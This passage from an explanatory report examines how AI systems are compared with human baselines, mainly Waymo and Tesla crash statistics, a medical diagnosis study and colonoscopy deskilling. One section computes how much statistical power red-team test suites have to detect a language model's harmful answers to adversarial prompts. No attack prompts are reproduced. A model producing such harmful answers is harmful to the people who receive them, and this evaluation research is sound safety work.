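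Testing many subgroups also makes false positives more likely. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 types. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, 11 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 43% of the time. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 11, nearly doubles the exposure needed for each one-sided test at 80% power.

A company that retests its record as the miles accumulate is more likely to get a false positive. Five equally spaced tests at the 5% level raise the overall risk to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With unlimited retesting, a significant result eventually becomes certain even if there is no difference. This matters most for results near the significance threshold. Waymo updates its figures regularly, but its 82% reduction in injury crashes is far too large for repeated testing to explain.

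*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for continuous checking. The test compares how probable the record would be under two chosen event rates, and stops once the record is sufficiently more probable under one rate than the other.

Suppose the test compares the human death rate with half that rate, with a false positive risk of about 5% and a false negative risk of about 20%. A fleet then passes as soon as it has driven 509 million miles plus another 127 million for each death so far. It fails if deaths come too quickly, for example if the third occurs within the first 96 million miles. A fleet with half the human death rate would need, on average, roughly 30% fewer miles than the 1.78 billion in the fixed test.

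A fleet without deaths has to drive 509 million miles, compared with 275 million under the zero-failure rule. Betschinske and colleagues therefore see the main advantage as being able to stop at any time, rather than a shorter minimum distance. They also warn that the required distance grows without limit as the two chosen rates get closer.

No test can easily correct for a period or an outcome chosen afterward because it looked good. A fleet with the human death rate has a 5% chance of driving a given 275 million miles without a death. Over a billion miles, it has a 40% chance of at least one death-free stretch that long. A company that reported only this stretch would appear to have met RAND's requirement.

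In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and their colleagues at Waymo recommend publishing human benchmarks in advance and justifying the reporting period. This advice also applies to Waymo's own results.

### Halving a harm rate of 1% in language models

The same calculations apply when developers test whether a new language model is safer than an old one. In red-team evaluations, testers send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and count how often it gives them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

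| Test suite | Prompts | Power to detect the halving |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites had 80% power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. That would take about 3,700 prompts for each model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one. With 3,700 prompts, the old model would give about 37 harmful answers and the new one about 18. If the old model's harm rate were 8%, half of the suites would have enough power to detect a halving.

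The power figures depend on the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so they are not a ranking of the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

The requirement is high partly because both counts are small. If the old model's harm rate were known to be exactly 1%, an exact test would need only about 1,900 prompts for the new model. Developers can bring the requirement closer to this number by running more prompts on the old model, which is much easier than gathering data on more fatal crashes.

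Putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing the rates of two models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 299 prompts, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below 1%. If it gives none to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the bound falls to 0.57%. AdvBench can therefore be large enough to show that a model meets a fixed limit of 1%, but too small to show reliably that the model has halved its predecessor's harm rate.

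A test is likely to show that a model is below the limit only if the model's true harm rate is well below it. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% would give no harmful answers to 520 prompts only 7% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, it would do so 59% of the time. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer, more than any of the eight suites contains.

All of these numbers assume independent prompts, but test designers often write many variations of the same request. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so each adds less information than a new kind of request. Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect:

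design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of variations and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A suite of 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the number of prompts needed per model would rise from 3,700 to roughly 12,500.

Repeated answers to the same prompt create a similar problem. Anthropic collected five answers from its Claude 2 model to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, but the rate of harmful answers can't be calculated because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. It did say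 that about half the sampled answers to one of the four prompts were harmful, so five answers to one prompt cannot count as five independent tests.

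## How the human baseline is built and how it can mislead

More exposure reduces the chance error in a comparison, but it cannot correct a human baseline that measures something different from the AI system's record. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, put the human rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. A fleet with two injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 57% higher than people's by the first figure and 70% lower by the second.

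Both figures start from police records. They differ because the researchers made different choices about places, vehicles and unreported crashes.

### What to count

The first step is to choose an outcome, which must mean the same thing for people and for the AI system. For example, Scanlon and colleagues advise against comparing crashes in which a vehicle is towed. People usually have a car towed because it can no longer drive, while a robotaxi may need a tow after a light knock to a sensor.

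Injuries are a better measure, but a human-driven car always has at least one person in it to injure, and a driverless car may have none. Of the 64 Waymo cars in driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought people might have reported to the police, 31 were empty. Empty cars lower the fleet's injury rate even if the fleet drives no better than people do. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in a Waymo car, so crashes in which an airbag deploys are a useful check.

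The human rate also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, to match a fleet's records. In 2022, US police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes. If an analyst used the crash rate, a fleet whose cars crash 1.9 times per million miles would look no better than people, although its rate is 42% below the human rate for crashed vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in five earlier publications.

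Counting injured people per mile can mislead, because the rate falls as a fleet grows even if each car crashes as often as before. In a larger fleet, more crashes involve two of the fleet's own cars. Such a crash hurts as many people as one between a fleet car and another car, but both cars' miles count toward the fleet's total.

The human baseline also has to match the AI system's roads and vehicles. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company still has few freeway miles. Nationally, the police-reported crash rate for passenger vehicles is 19% higher on surface streets than on all roads, and in San Francisco it is 33% higher. Including human freeway driving would make people look safer than they are on the streets where the robotaxis operate. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since built separate freeway baselines in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

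Location affects the baseline even more. The table shows the 2022 baselines that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for surface streets, in crashed passenger vehicles per million miles.

| Area | Injury, as recorded | Injury, corrected for underreporting | Airbag deployed | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.21 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix) | 1.24 | 1.81 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
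| Los Angeles County | 1.54 | 2.26 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| San Francisco County | 3.98 | 5.82 | 1.79 | 0.31 |

San Francisco's rate is 3.3 times the national one for injury crashes but only 1.8 times for airbag crashes. A national baseline would make any robotaxi company working mainly in San Francisco look much worse than it is. But the county's rate for fatal crashes is based on only 34 vehicles, so its standard error is at least 17%.

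### Crashes missing from the records

Companies must report almost every injury crash involving a driverless car, but human drivers often don't report theirs. If police records miss a share u of human crashes, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 1 − u. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so correcting for them multiplies the recorded rate by 1.47.

The 32% estimate comes from a national telephone survey, insurance records and other sources, so it has no simple confidence interval. It may also be wrong for a particular city. Scanlon and colleagues cite a comparison of hospital and police records in San Francisco, in which 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists had no police report. The county's rate would be 5.0 per million miles if 20% of injury crashes there went unreported, and 6.6 if 40% did.

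Waymo does not adjust its baselines for serious injuries and airbag deployments to account for crashes missing from police records. Police probably miss some of these crashes too, so the baselines are more likely to understate the human rate than to overstate it.

Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from the driverless data and left the human data unchanged. Three researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They judged that 22% of the 736 incidents, including doubtful cases, would have been reported.

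This avoids having to estimate how many crashes people leave unreported, but it relies on judgment. The researchers assumed, for example, that a crash would probably not have led to a police report if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. As a check, they searched the companies' reports for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the incidents they had judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they had judged not reportable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses narrower and wider definitions of a reportable crash, for both people and driverless cars, to handle this uncertainty.

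A comparison can correct for unreported human crashes either by removing minor crashes from the fleet's record or by adding unreported ones to the human record. Doing both would correct for the same problem twice and exaggerate the fleet's advantage.

Minor crashes are much harder to compare. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, while a study that filmed ordinary drivers put the figure at 84%. The national rate for all crashes is 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles under the first estimate and 19.8 under the second. A fleet with a rate of 12 would therefore be 34% worse than people under the first estimate but 39% better under the second.

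In June 2025, NHTSA also changed which minor crashes companies must report. They now have to report crashes causing less than $1,000 of damage only in certain cases, such as when the driverless car hit something. No human data follow the same rule, so Waymo (2025) announced in its release notes that it would stop comparing crashes of this kind with human ones.

### Weighting a city by where the robotaxis drive

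A citywide rate can still be the wrong baseline, because robotaxis go where passengers want to go. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided each county into cells of about half a square mile and calculated the human crash rate in each one. They then averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the fleet's mileage there:

weighted baseline = Σ(m_s × r_s) / Σm_s

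Here m_s is the number of miles the fleet drove in cell s, and r_s is the human crash rate in that cell. The result is an estimate of how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as the robotaxis.

Suppose people have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles downtown, their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. A fleet that drives 60% of its miles downtown needs a baseline of 2.8, which is the rate people would have with that mix of driving. If the fleet has 1.6 crashes per million miles, it only matches the ordinary human average, but its crash rate is 43% lower than that of people driving in the same places.

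Based on Waymo's miles through June 2024, this weighting raised the injury baseline by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. It can also lower the baseline, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. This happened with the company's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco, which were mostly in the Sunset, a relatively safe neighborhood.

When Waymo adopted the method in October 2024, its human baseline for injury crashes across all cities rose from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles would have gone from 66% below the baseline to 74% below it without any change in its driving.

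The adjustment is much less certain for deaths. In San Francisco it raised the baseline for deaths by 10%, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a 12% decrease to a 34% increase.

Conditions other than place also matter, such as time of day. Waymo did 41% of its San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for people. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the injury baseline by 5% and the airbag baseline by 16%. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for time and place together because the detailed mileage data are annual averages. The data also have gaps for small local roads, which limits how finely anyone can divide a city.

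### The RAVE checklist

Because there are many ways to build a baseline, researchers can pick one that suits them. RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) is an attempt to set common standards. Its 15 recommendations cover a study's validity, its transparency and the interpretation of its results. Its authors came from universities, the insurance industry, and companies including Waymo and Cruise.

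In the checklist, Scanlon and colleagues tell researchers to first identify conditions that affect crash risk and check whether the AI system and people encounter them equally often. If not, researchers can exclude the driving that does not match, reweight it, or analyze each condition separately. They should describe both datasets and the deployment in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and be cautious about applying results from mild crashes to severe ones.

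Often no fully accurate correction exists. Researchers should show the result under several assumptions, or choose the assumption that makes the AI system look less safe. The second option protects against false positives but makes false negatives more likely, because a baseline that is too low can hide a real improvement.

The checklist does not prescribe specific data or methods. Two of the IIHS study's three authors helped write it alongside Waymo's researchers, and the two groups still use different baselines, 1.27 and 6.71.

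### San Francisco from 1.27 to 6.71

Most of this gap can be traced using the published figures. The last column keeps Waymo's injury crash rate fixed at 0.67 per million miles to show the effect of the baseline alone.

| Human baseline | Injury crash rate | Increase over previous row | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco urban area, 2022–2024 (IIHS) | 1.27 | | 47% |
| The same area, 2022 only | 1.39 | 9% | 52% |
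| San Francisco County, passenger vehicles, 2022 | 3.98 | 186% | 83% |
| With 32% of injury crashes unreported | 5.82 | 46% | 88% |
| Waymo's current baseline | 6.71 | 15% | 90% |

Most of the gap comes from the difference in area covered. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's service at the time was roughly limited to San Francisco. In 2022, San Francisco County had about 10% of the area's surface-street miles but 30% of its vehicles in injury crashes. That works out to about 4.0 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in the county, compared with 1.1 in the rest of the area. The split is approximate because the two groups define roads and vehicles slightly differently.

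The county is a closer match than the wider area for judging how well robotaxis drive in the city. Teoh and colleagues consider the wider area a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it and its boundaries are easy to define.

The small difference between the first two rows may partly come from an error in the mileage data. From 2023 to 2024, recorded miles in the San Francisco area rose 29%, while the number of vehicles in injury crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate fell from 1.39 to 1.09. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that it did not affect their overall conclusions.

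The last step is the hardest to explain, because Chen and colleagues' 38% adjustment would have raised 5.82 to 8.0, but Waymo's current figure is only 15% higher than 5.82. Waymo now lists its miles there under "San Francisco Bay Area", so one likely reason is that it drives more outside the city, where crash rates are lower. The 15% may therefore reflect both a change in area and the weighting.

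The table also doesn't show that estimates of Waymo's own rate differ. Teoh and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.31 rather than 0.67. They excluded injury crashes that people would probably not have reported, and they used data only through 2024, by which time Waymo had driven 16 million miles in San Francisco. The published figures do not show how much each of these choices contributed to the difference.

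Comparing each group's figure for Waymo with its own human baseline gives a reduction of 76% for IIHS and 90% for Waymo, which are much closer than the baselines. Comparing one group's figure for Waymo with the other's baseline gives reductions from 47% to 95%. The remaining disagreement could be due to chance, because the IIHS figure for Waymo is based on only five injury crashes, and the 95% confidence interval for the IIHS reduction runs from 43% to 92%.

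The baseline for airbag crashes is less sensitive to these choices. Waymo's human baseline for San Francisco is 1.93 airbag crashes per million miles, only 8% above the unadjusted county rate of 1.79. Waymo's own rate is 84% below the first figure and 82% below the second.

If a baseline is too high by a factor of k, the true ratio of the AI system's rate to the human rate is k times the reported ratio. A reported 90% reduction shrinks to 80% if the baseline is twice the true human rate, and disappears only if the baseline is ten times the true rate. A reported 20% reduction disappears if the baseline is 25% too high.

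### Which people?

Even if crash rates were measured perfectly, researchers would still have to decide whose driving the human baseline should represent. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026) lists this choice among the main problems with defining "safe enough" as safer than a human driver.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
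|---|---|---|
| All local drivers | Would replacing average driving reduce crashes? | Unreported crashes and mismatched conditions |
| Sober, attentive drivers | Does the system drive as well as a person can? | Nobody records how many miles they drive |
| Ride-hail drivers | Is a robotaxi safer than the ride it replaces? | Little public data |
| Drivers of recent cars | What does automation add to modern safety features? | Mileage by vehicle age is hard to match |

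Waymo compares its system with the average of all drivers because it wants to measure the effect on the existing level of safety. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose impaired drivers account for 30% of fatal crashes but only 2% of miles. Everyone else would then have a fatal crash rate 29% below the average. A system with a rate 20% below the average would therefore be worse than the average unimpaired driver.

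For this stricter comparison, Waymo uses a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", which predicts how a sober driver who is already looking at the danger would respond. Waymo can put the model and its own software in the same simulated situation and compare the results. But it cannot derive a crash rate per mile from NIEON, because real drivers move in and out of this state and no one records how many miles they drive in it.

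In 2023, Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried to measure directly how often ride-hail drivers in San Francisco crash, using 5.6 million miles of driving in leased cars. They worked with General Motors and Virginia Tech, and Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, used the result as its main baseline. The researchers estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. Crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, which they defined as any impact at 5 miles per hour or more, occurred once per 85,027 miles, or about 12 per million.

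These rates are far higher than the police-based ones. San Francisco's police-based rate for all crashes is only 17.6 per million miles, even with the larger of the two corrections for unreported minor crashes. But the study combined insurance claims with sensor data that can pick up very light contacts, so the gap does not show that ride-hail drivers are almost four times as dangerous as other people. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, also criticize some of the study's assumptions, including its use of a higher crash rate to estimate crashes across the city, which would make human ride-hail driving look worse than it is.

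Recent cars are a more demanding baseline because they have better brakes, structures and warning systems. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's vehicles with both the general population and cars from model years 2018 to 2021. They reported that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than the newer cars. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 20% fewer such claims than the general population, so a system that beat the general population by only 20% would have had no advantage over the newer cars.

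### Tesla's comparisons for supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches and remains responsible. In November 2025, Tesla reported about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system in use, compared with about 699,000 miles for the average US driver. That is 0.20 major collisions per million miles compared with 1.43, a reduction of 86%.

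Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys. It includes crashes in which the driver switched the system off in the five seconds before impact, so a last-moment takeover does not remove a crash from the record.

The US average looks too high for that definition. Scanlon and colleagues put the national rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle at 0.97 per million miles on surface streets, where crashes are more common than on all roads combined. Using 0.97 would lower Tesla's reduction to 80%. If Tesla counts only airbags in its own cars, the baseline should be lower still. In Waymo's cities, human drivers' rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in their own vehicle is about two-thirds of the rate for any vehicle. A similar ratio nationally would give a baseline of about 0.64 and a reduction of 69%.

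Differences in road mix can also make a system look safer than people when it isn't. Suppose people have 0.5 major crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on other roads, and do 30% of their driving on freeways. Their average is 1.55. A system that is exactly as safe as people on each type of road, but does 90% of its driving on freeways, would average 0.65 and appear 58% safer.

Tesla's earlier quarterly reports showed a 43% lower crash rate for cars in a more automated mode than for those in a less automated one, but adjusting for freeway driving reduced the difference to 10%. Adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would have raised the reported crash rates by 11%.

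Tesla's 2025 method addresses part of this criticism. It gives separate results for highways and other roads, and includes Teslas that people drive without the system. Comparing against these manually driven Teslas is more informative than comparing against the US average, because Teslas are newer than most cars and have more safety features. But drivers still choose when to use the system, and they may avoid it in bad weather or on difficult roads.

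Changing the baseline does not remove the effect of the human supervisor. Suppose the system makes a mistake that would cause a major crash once every 10,000 miles, and the driver prevents 99.8% of those crashes. Supervised cars would then have one major crash per 5 million miles, which is close to Tesla's figure. Without a supervisor, the same software would have major crashes 500 times as often. Tesla's data can therefore support a claim about drivers using the system, but not about the system driving alone.

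### Doctors without their usual tools

Medicine has no equivalent of police crash records for most diagnostic errors, so researchers often recruit a small group of doctors and test them on the same cases as the AI. The result depends on who the doctors are, which cases they see and what help they are allowed.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or doctor started with a short description of the case, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right in up to 85.5% of cases, while the 21 practicing doctors, from the United States and Britain, averaged 20%.

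The doctors were generalists, and they had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. In practice, a generalist with a baffling case would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The study therefore compares MAI-DxO with generalists working from memory, rather than with the care patients normally get.

Compared with doctors who were 20% accurate, MAI-DxO made 82% fewer errors. If the doctors had been allowed their usual tools and colleagues, and this had raised their accuracy to 50%, the reduction would have been 71%. The AI would still have a large advantage, but the headline figure can depend a good deal on the rules for the human group.

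The cases also limit the comparison. They include no healthy patients, so the study could not measure how often the AI would raise a false alarm. Journals choose these cases because they are unusual, so the study also could not estimate how often either side misses a lethal disease in ordinary practice. That would require following a normal run of patients until their true diagnoses became clear.

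*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and found widespread weaknesses in how researchers built and reported them. It recommends that researchers decide which population the participants should represent, recruit enough of them for adequate statistical power, and give people and AI comparable tasks and instructions. It also recommends reporting participants' qualifications, training, pay and access to tools.

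The number of participants matters as well as the number of answers, because one doctor's answers tend to be alike, as do a language model's answers to variations of one prompt.

### Baselines that move

A human baseline also goes out of date. Waymo's baseline still uses crash data from 2022, when the US had 1.33 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By 2025, the rate had fallen to 1.10. A fleet that matched the 2025 rate would look 17% safer than people when compared with the 2022 rate. Injury crashes may not have fallen by the same amount, but with a current baseline, analysts wouldn't need to estimate the change.

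In medicine, AI may change how well people perform. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, when doctors used it for only some procedures.

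| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This may be because doctors came to rely on the AI and searched less carefully when it was off.

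The choice of baseline period determines whether the AI appears to help. Its detection rate was 3 percentage points lower than the doctors' earlier rate and 3 points higher than their later one. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a larger study with the same rates could support opposite conclusions depending on the baseline period.

The study was observational, so the fall could have other causes. Doctors may have had a heavier workload, or patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patient characteristics such as age and sex did not remove the difference. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tested both groups without it, would give stronger evidence about whether their skills had declined.

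## What driverless car fleets have shown so far

Almost all the public evidence on how driverless cars compare with people comes from Waymo's fleet, because no other company publishes full mileage figures. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Across all its cities, the fleet had covered about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 it had covered 271.3 million, more than four-fifths of them after 2024.

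### Waymo's results from 7 million to 271 million miles

In Waymo's comparison at 7.1 million miles, its driverless cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human baseline, but they had not driven far enough to compare severe crashes. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo repeated the analysis in 2025 at 56.7 million miles, which was enough to compare crashes with a serious injury or death. The cars had 85% fewer of these than the baseline.

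Waymo's estimate of the reduction in injury crashes has since stayed at 82%, in updates at 170 million, 220 million and 271.3 million miles. Over the same three updates, the estimated reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death rose from 92% to 94% and then 95%. That rise doesn't mean that the cars improved, because a total of three such crashes fits all three percentages. Waymo therefore seems to have driven another 100 million miles without another such crash.

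The table shows the latest results, with counts calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human baseline as known.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
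| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 286 | 13 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance can't explain any of these differences, and only a very large error in the baseline could. If Waymo's baseline for serious injuries were twice the true human rate, human drivers would be expected to have 29 such crashes, and the lower end of the interval for the reduction would still be 70%.

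In 67 of the 80 airbag crashes involving Waymo's cars, airbags deployed only in other vehicles. When a person is driving, the car's own airbags deploy in about two-thirds of airbag crashes. Front airbags mostly deploy when a car runs into something, so the difference suggests that Waymo's cars seldom crash hard into anything and that other drivers initiate most of their severe crashes.

The improvement varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

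The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, while the crash rate per mile fell.

### How firm is the count of three?

Waymo takes the injury grades for its serious category from police reports because the human baseline also comes from police reports. If Waymo can't get the report before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown", so the serious count can rise later.

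The city figures imply that one of the three crashes happened in the Phoenix area and two in the San Francisco area. But at least two crashes in the Phoenix area could qualify. One is a fatal crash in Tempe in September 2025, and the other is a crash in Scottsdale in June 2026. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of the Scottsdale crash, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries. Waymo may not have counted this crash because it didn't have the police report yet, or because the police graded the injury as less severe. With a fourth crash, the reduction would be 93%, with an interval from 82% to 98%.

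More crashes have happened since the published data ended. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the center line and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was in critical condition. Waymo also reported alleged serious injuries after crashes in Los Angeles in September and Atlanta in October. In both, a car traveling at high speed came into the Waymo's path from the wrong side of the road.

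If all four of these crashes eventually count and there are no others, the fleet would have had seven serious crashes by the end of October. About 73 would be expected, assuming Waymo kept up its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week. That would be a 90% reduction, so the overall finding would hold.

Results for single cities are less stable. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles because it counted none there in 67 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 10. The interval for that reduction starts at 63%, and the July crash alone could bring the reported figure below 100%.

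### What companies have to report

The crash counts come from reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has been in force since 2021. It applies when a car's automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash. Companies had to report crashes involving a death, a trip to the hospital, a tow, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They also had to report minor contacts and crashes that the car allegedly contributed to without touching anyone.

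The June 2025 amendment, which ended the reporting of many minor contacts, also changed the reporting form. Waymo says in its release notes that the amendment will not affect its counts of injuries or airbag deployments, since companies must still report all of those crashes. But the form no longer has a field for whether the police are investigating, and a single field now covers airbags in all vehicles. Outside researchers therefore have less information for checking how companies classify crashes.

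The order, which NHTSA designed to find defects, does not require companies to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

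### The IIHS study

The most detailed independent check is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered only 977 incidents because companies often file several updates on one crash and two companies sometimes report the same one. They then removed incidents that were not on a public road, were not really crashes (such as a parking gate's arm touching a car) or happened while a person was driving. They also removed two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

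For each incident, the three researchers judged whether people would have reported it to the police. They also recorded the type of crash, which vehicle struck the other and whether the driverless car was the main contributor. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged that people would or might have reported 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver, and counted all 64 to be conservative.

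Those cars had driven 50 million miles, for a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Over roughly the same years, people drove 222 billion miles on surface streets in the same urban areas and had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Ratio to the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
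| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Waymo car hit another from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Waymo car hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes, and it doesn't depend much on the researchers' judgment. At the human rate, the fleet would have had about 203 crashes, 139 more than the researchers counted. They judged 308 other driverless Waymo incidents too minor to report, and they would have to be wrong about 45% of those to erase the difference. If they had counted only the 25 crashes they marked "yes", the reduction would be 88%.

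The fleet's mix of cities also has little effect on the estimated reduction. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than people did, and people there have fewer police-reported crashes per mile than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

Results for the individual cities are less certain. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and an exact interval for it runs from 4% to 58%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's, but two crashes in 555,000 miles are too little data to conclude much about the city.

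Waymo had three cyclist crashes, and 2.5 would be expected at the human rate. The interval includes rates from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Reliably showing that Waymo had halved the human rate would take about 385 million miles of driving.

Waymo's own figures look much better, with nine cyclist injury crashes, 86% fewer than the 65 expected. Most of the contrast comes from the human baselines. Waymo's works out to 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 0.05, even though it includes crashes without injuries. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, which probably have more cyclists than the wider urban area. At Teoh and colleagues' rate, people would have had about 14 cyclist crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's nine would then be 34% fewer, and the difference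 would not be statistically significant. Whether Waymo has shown that its cars are safer for cyclists therefore depends on which baseline is more accurate.

The study also gives some evidence about fault. Waymo's car struck the other party in 11 of the 64 crashes and was standing still just before 28 of them. The researchers considered it the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in 10.

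The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. But Waymo would have had to report three times its actual mileage to hide a crash rate as high as human drivers'.

### Empty cars

Empty cars lower a fleet's injury rate. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026.

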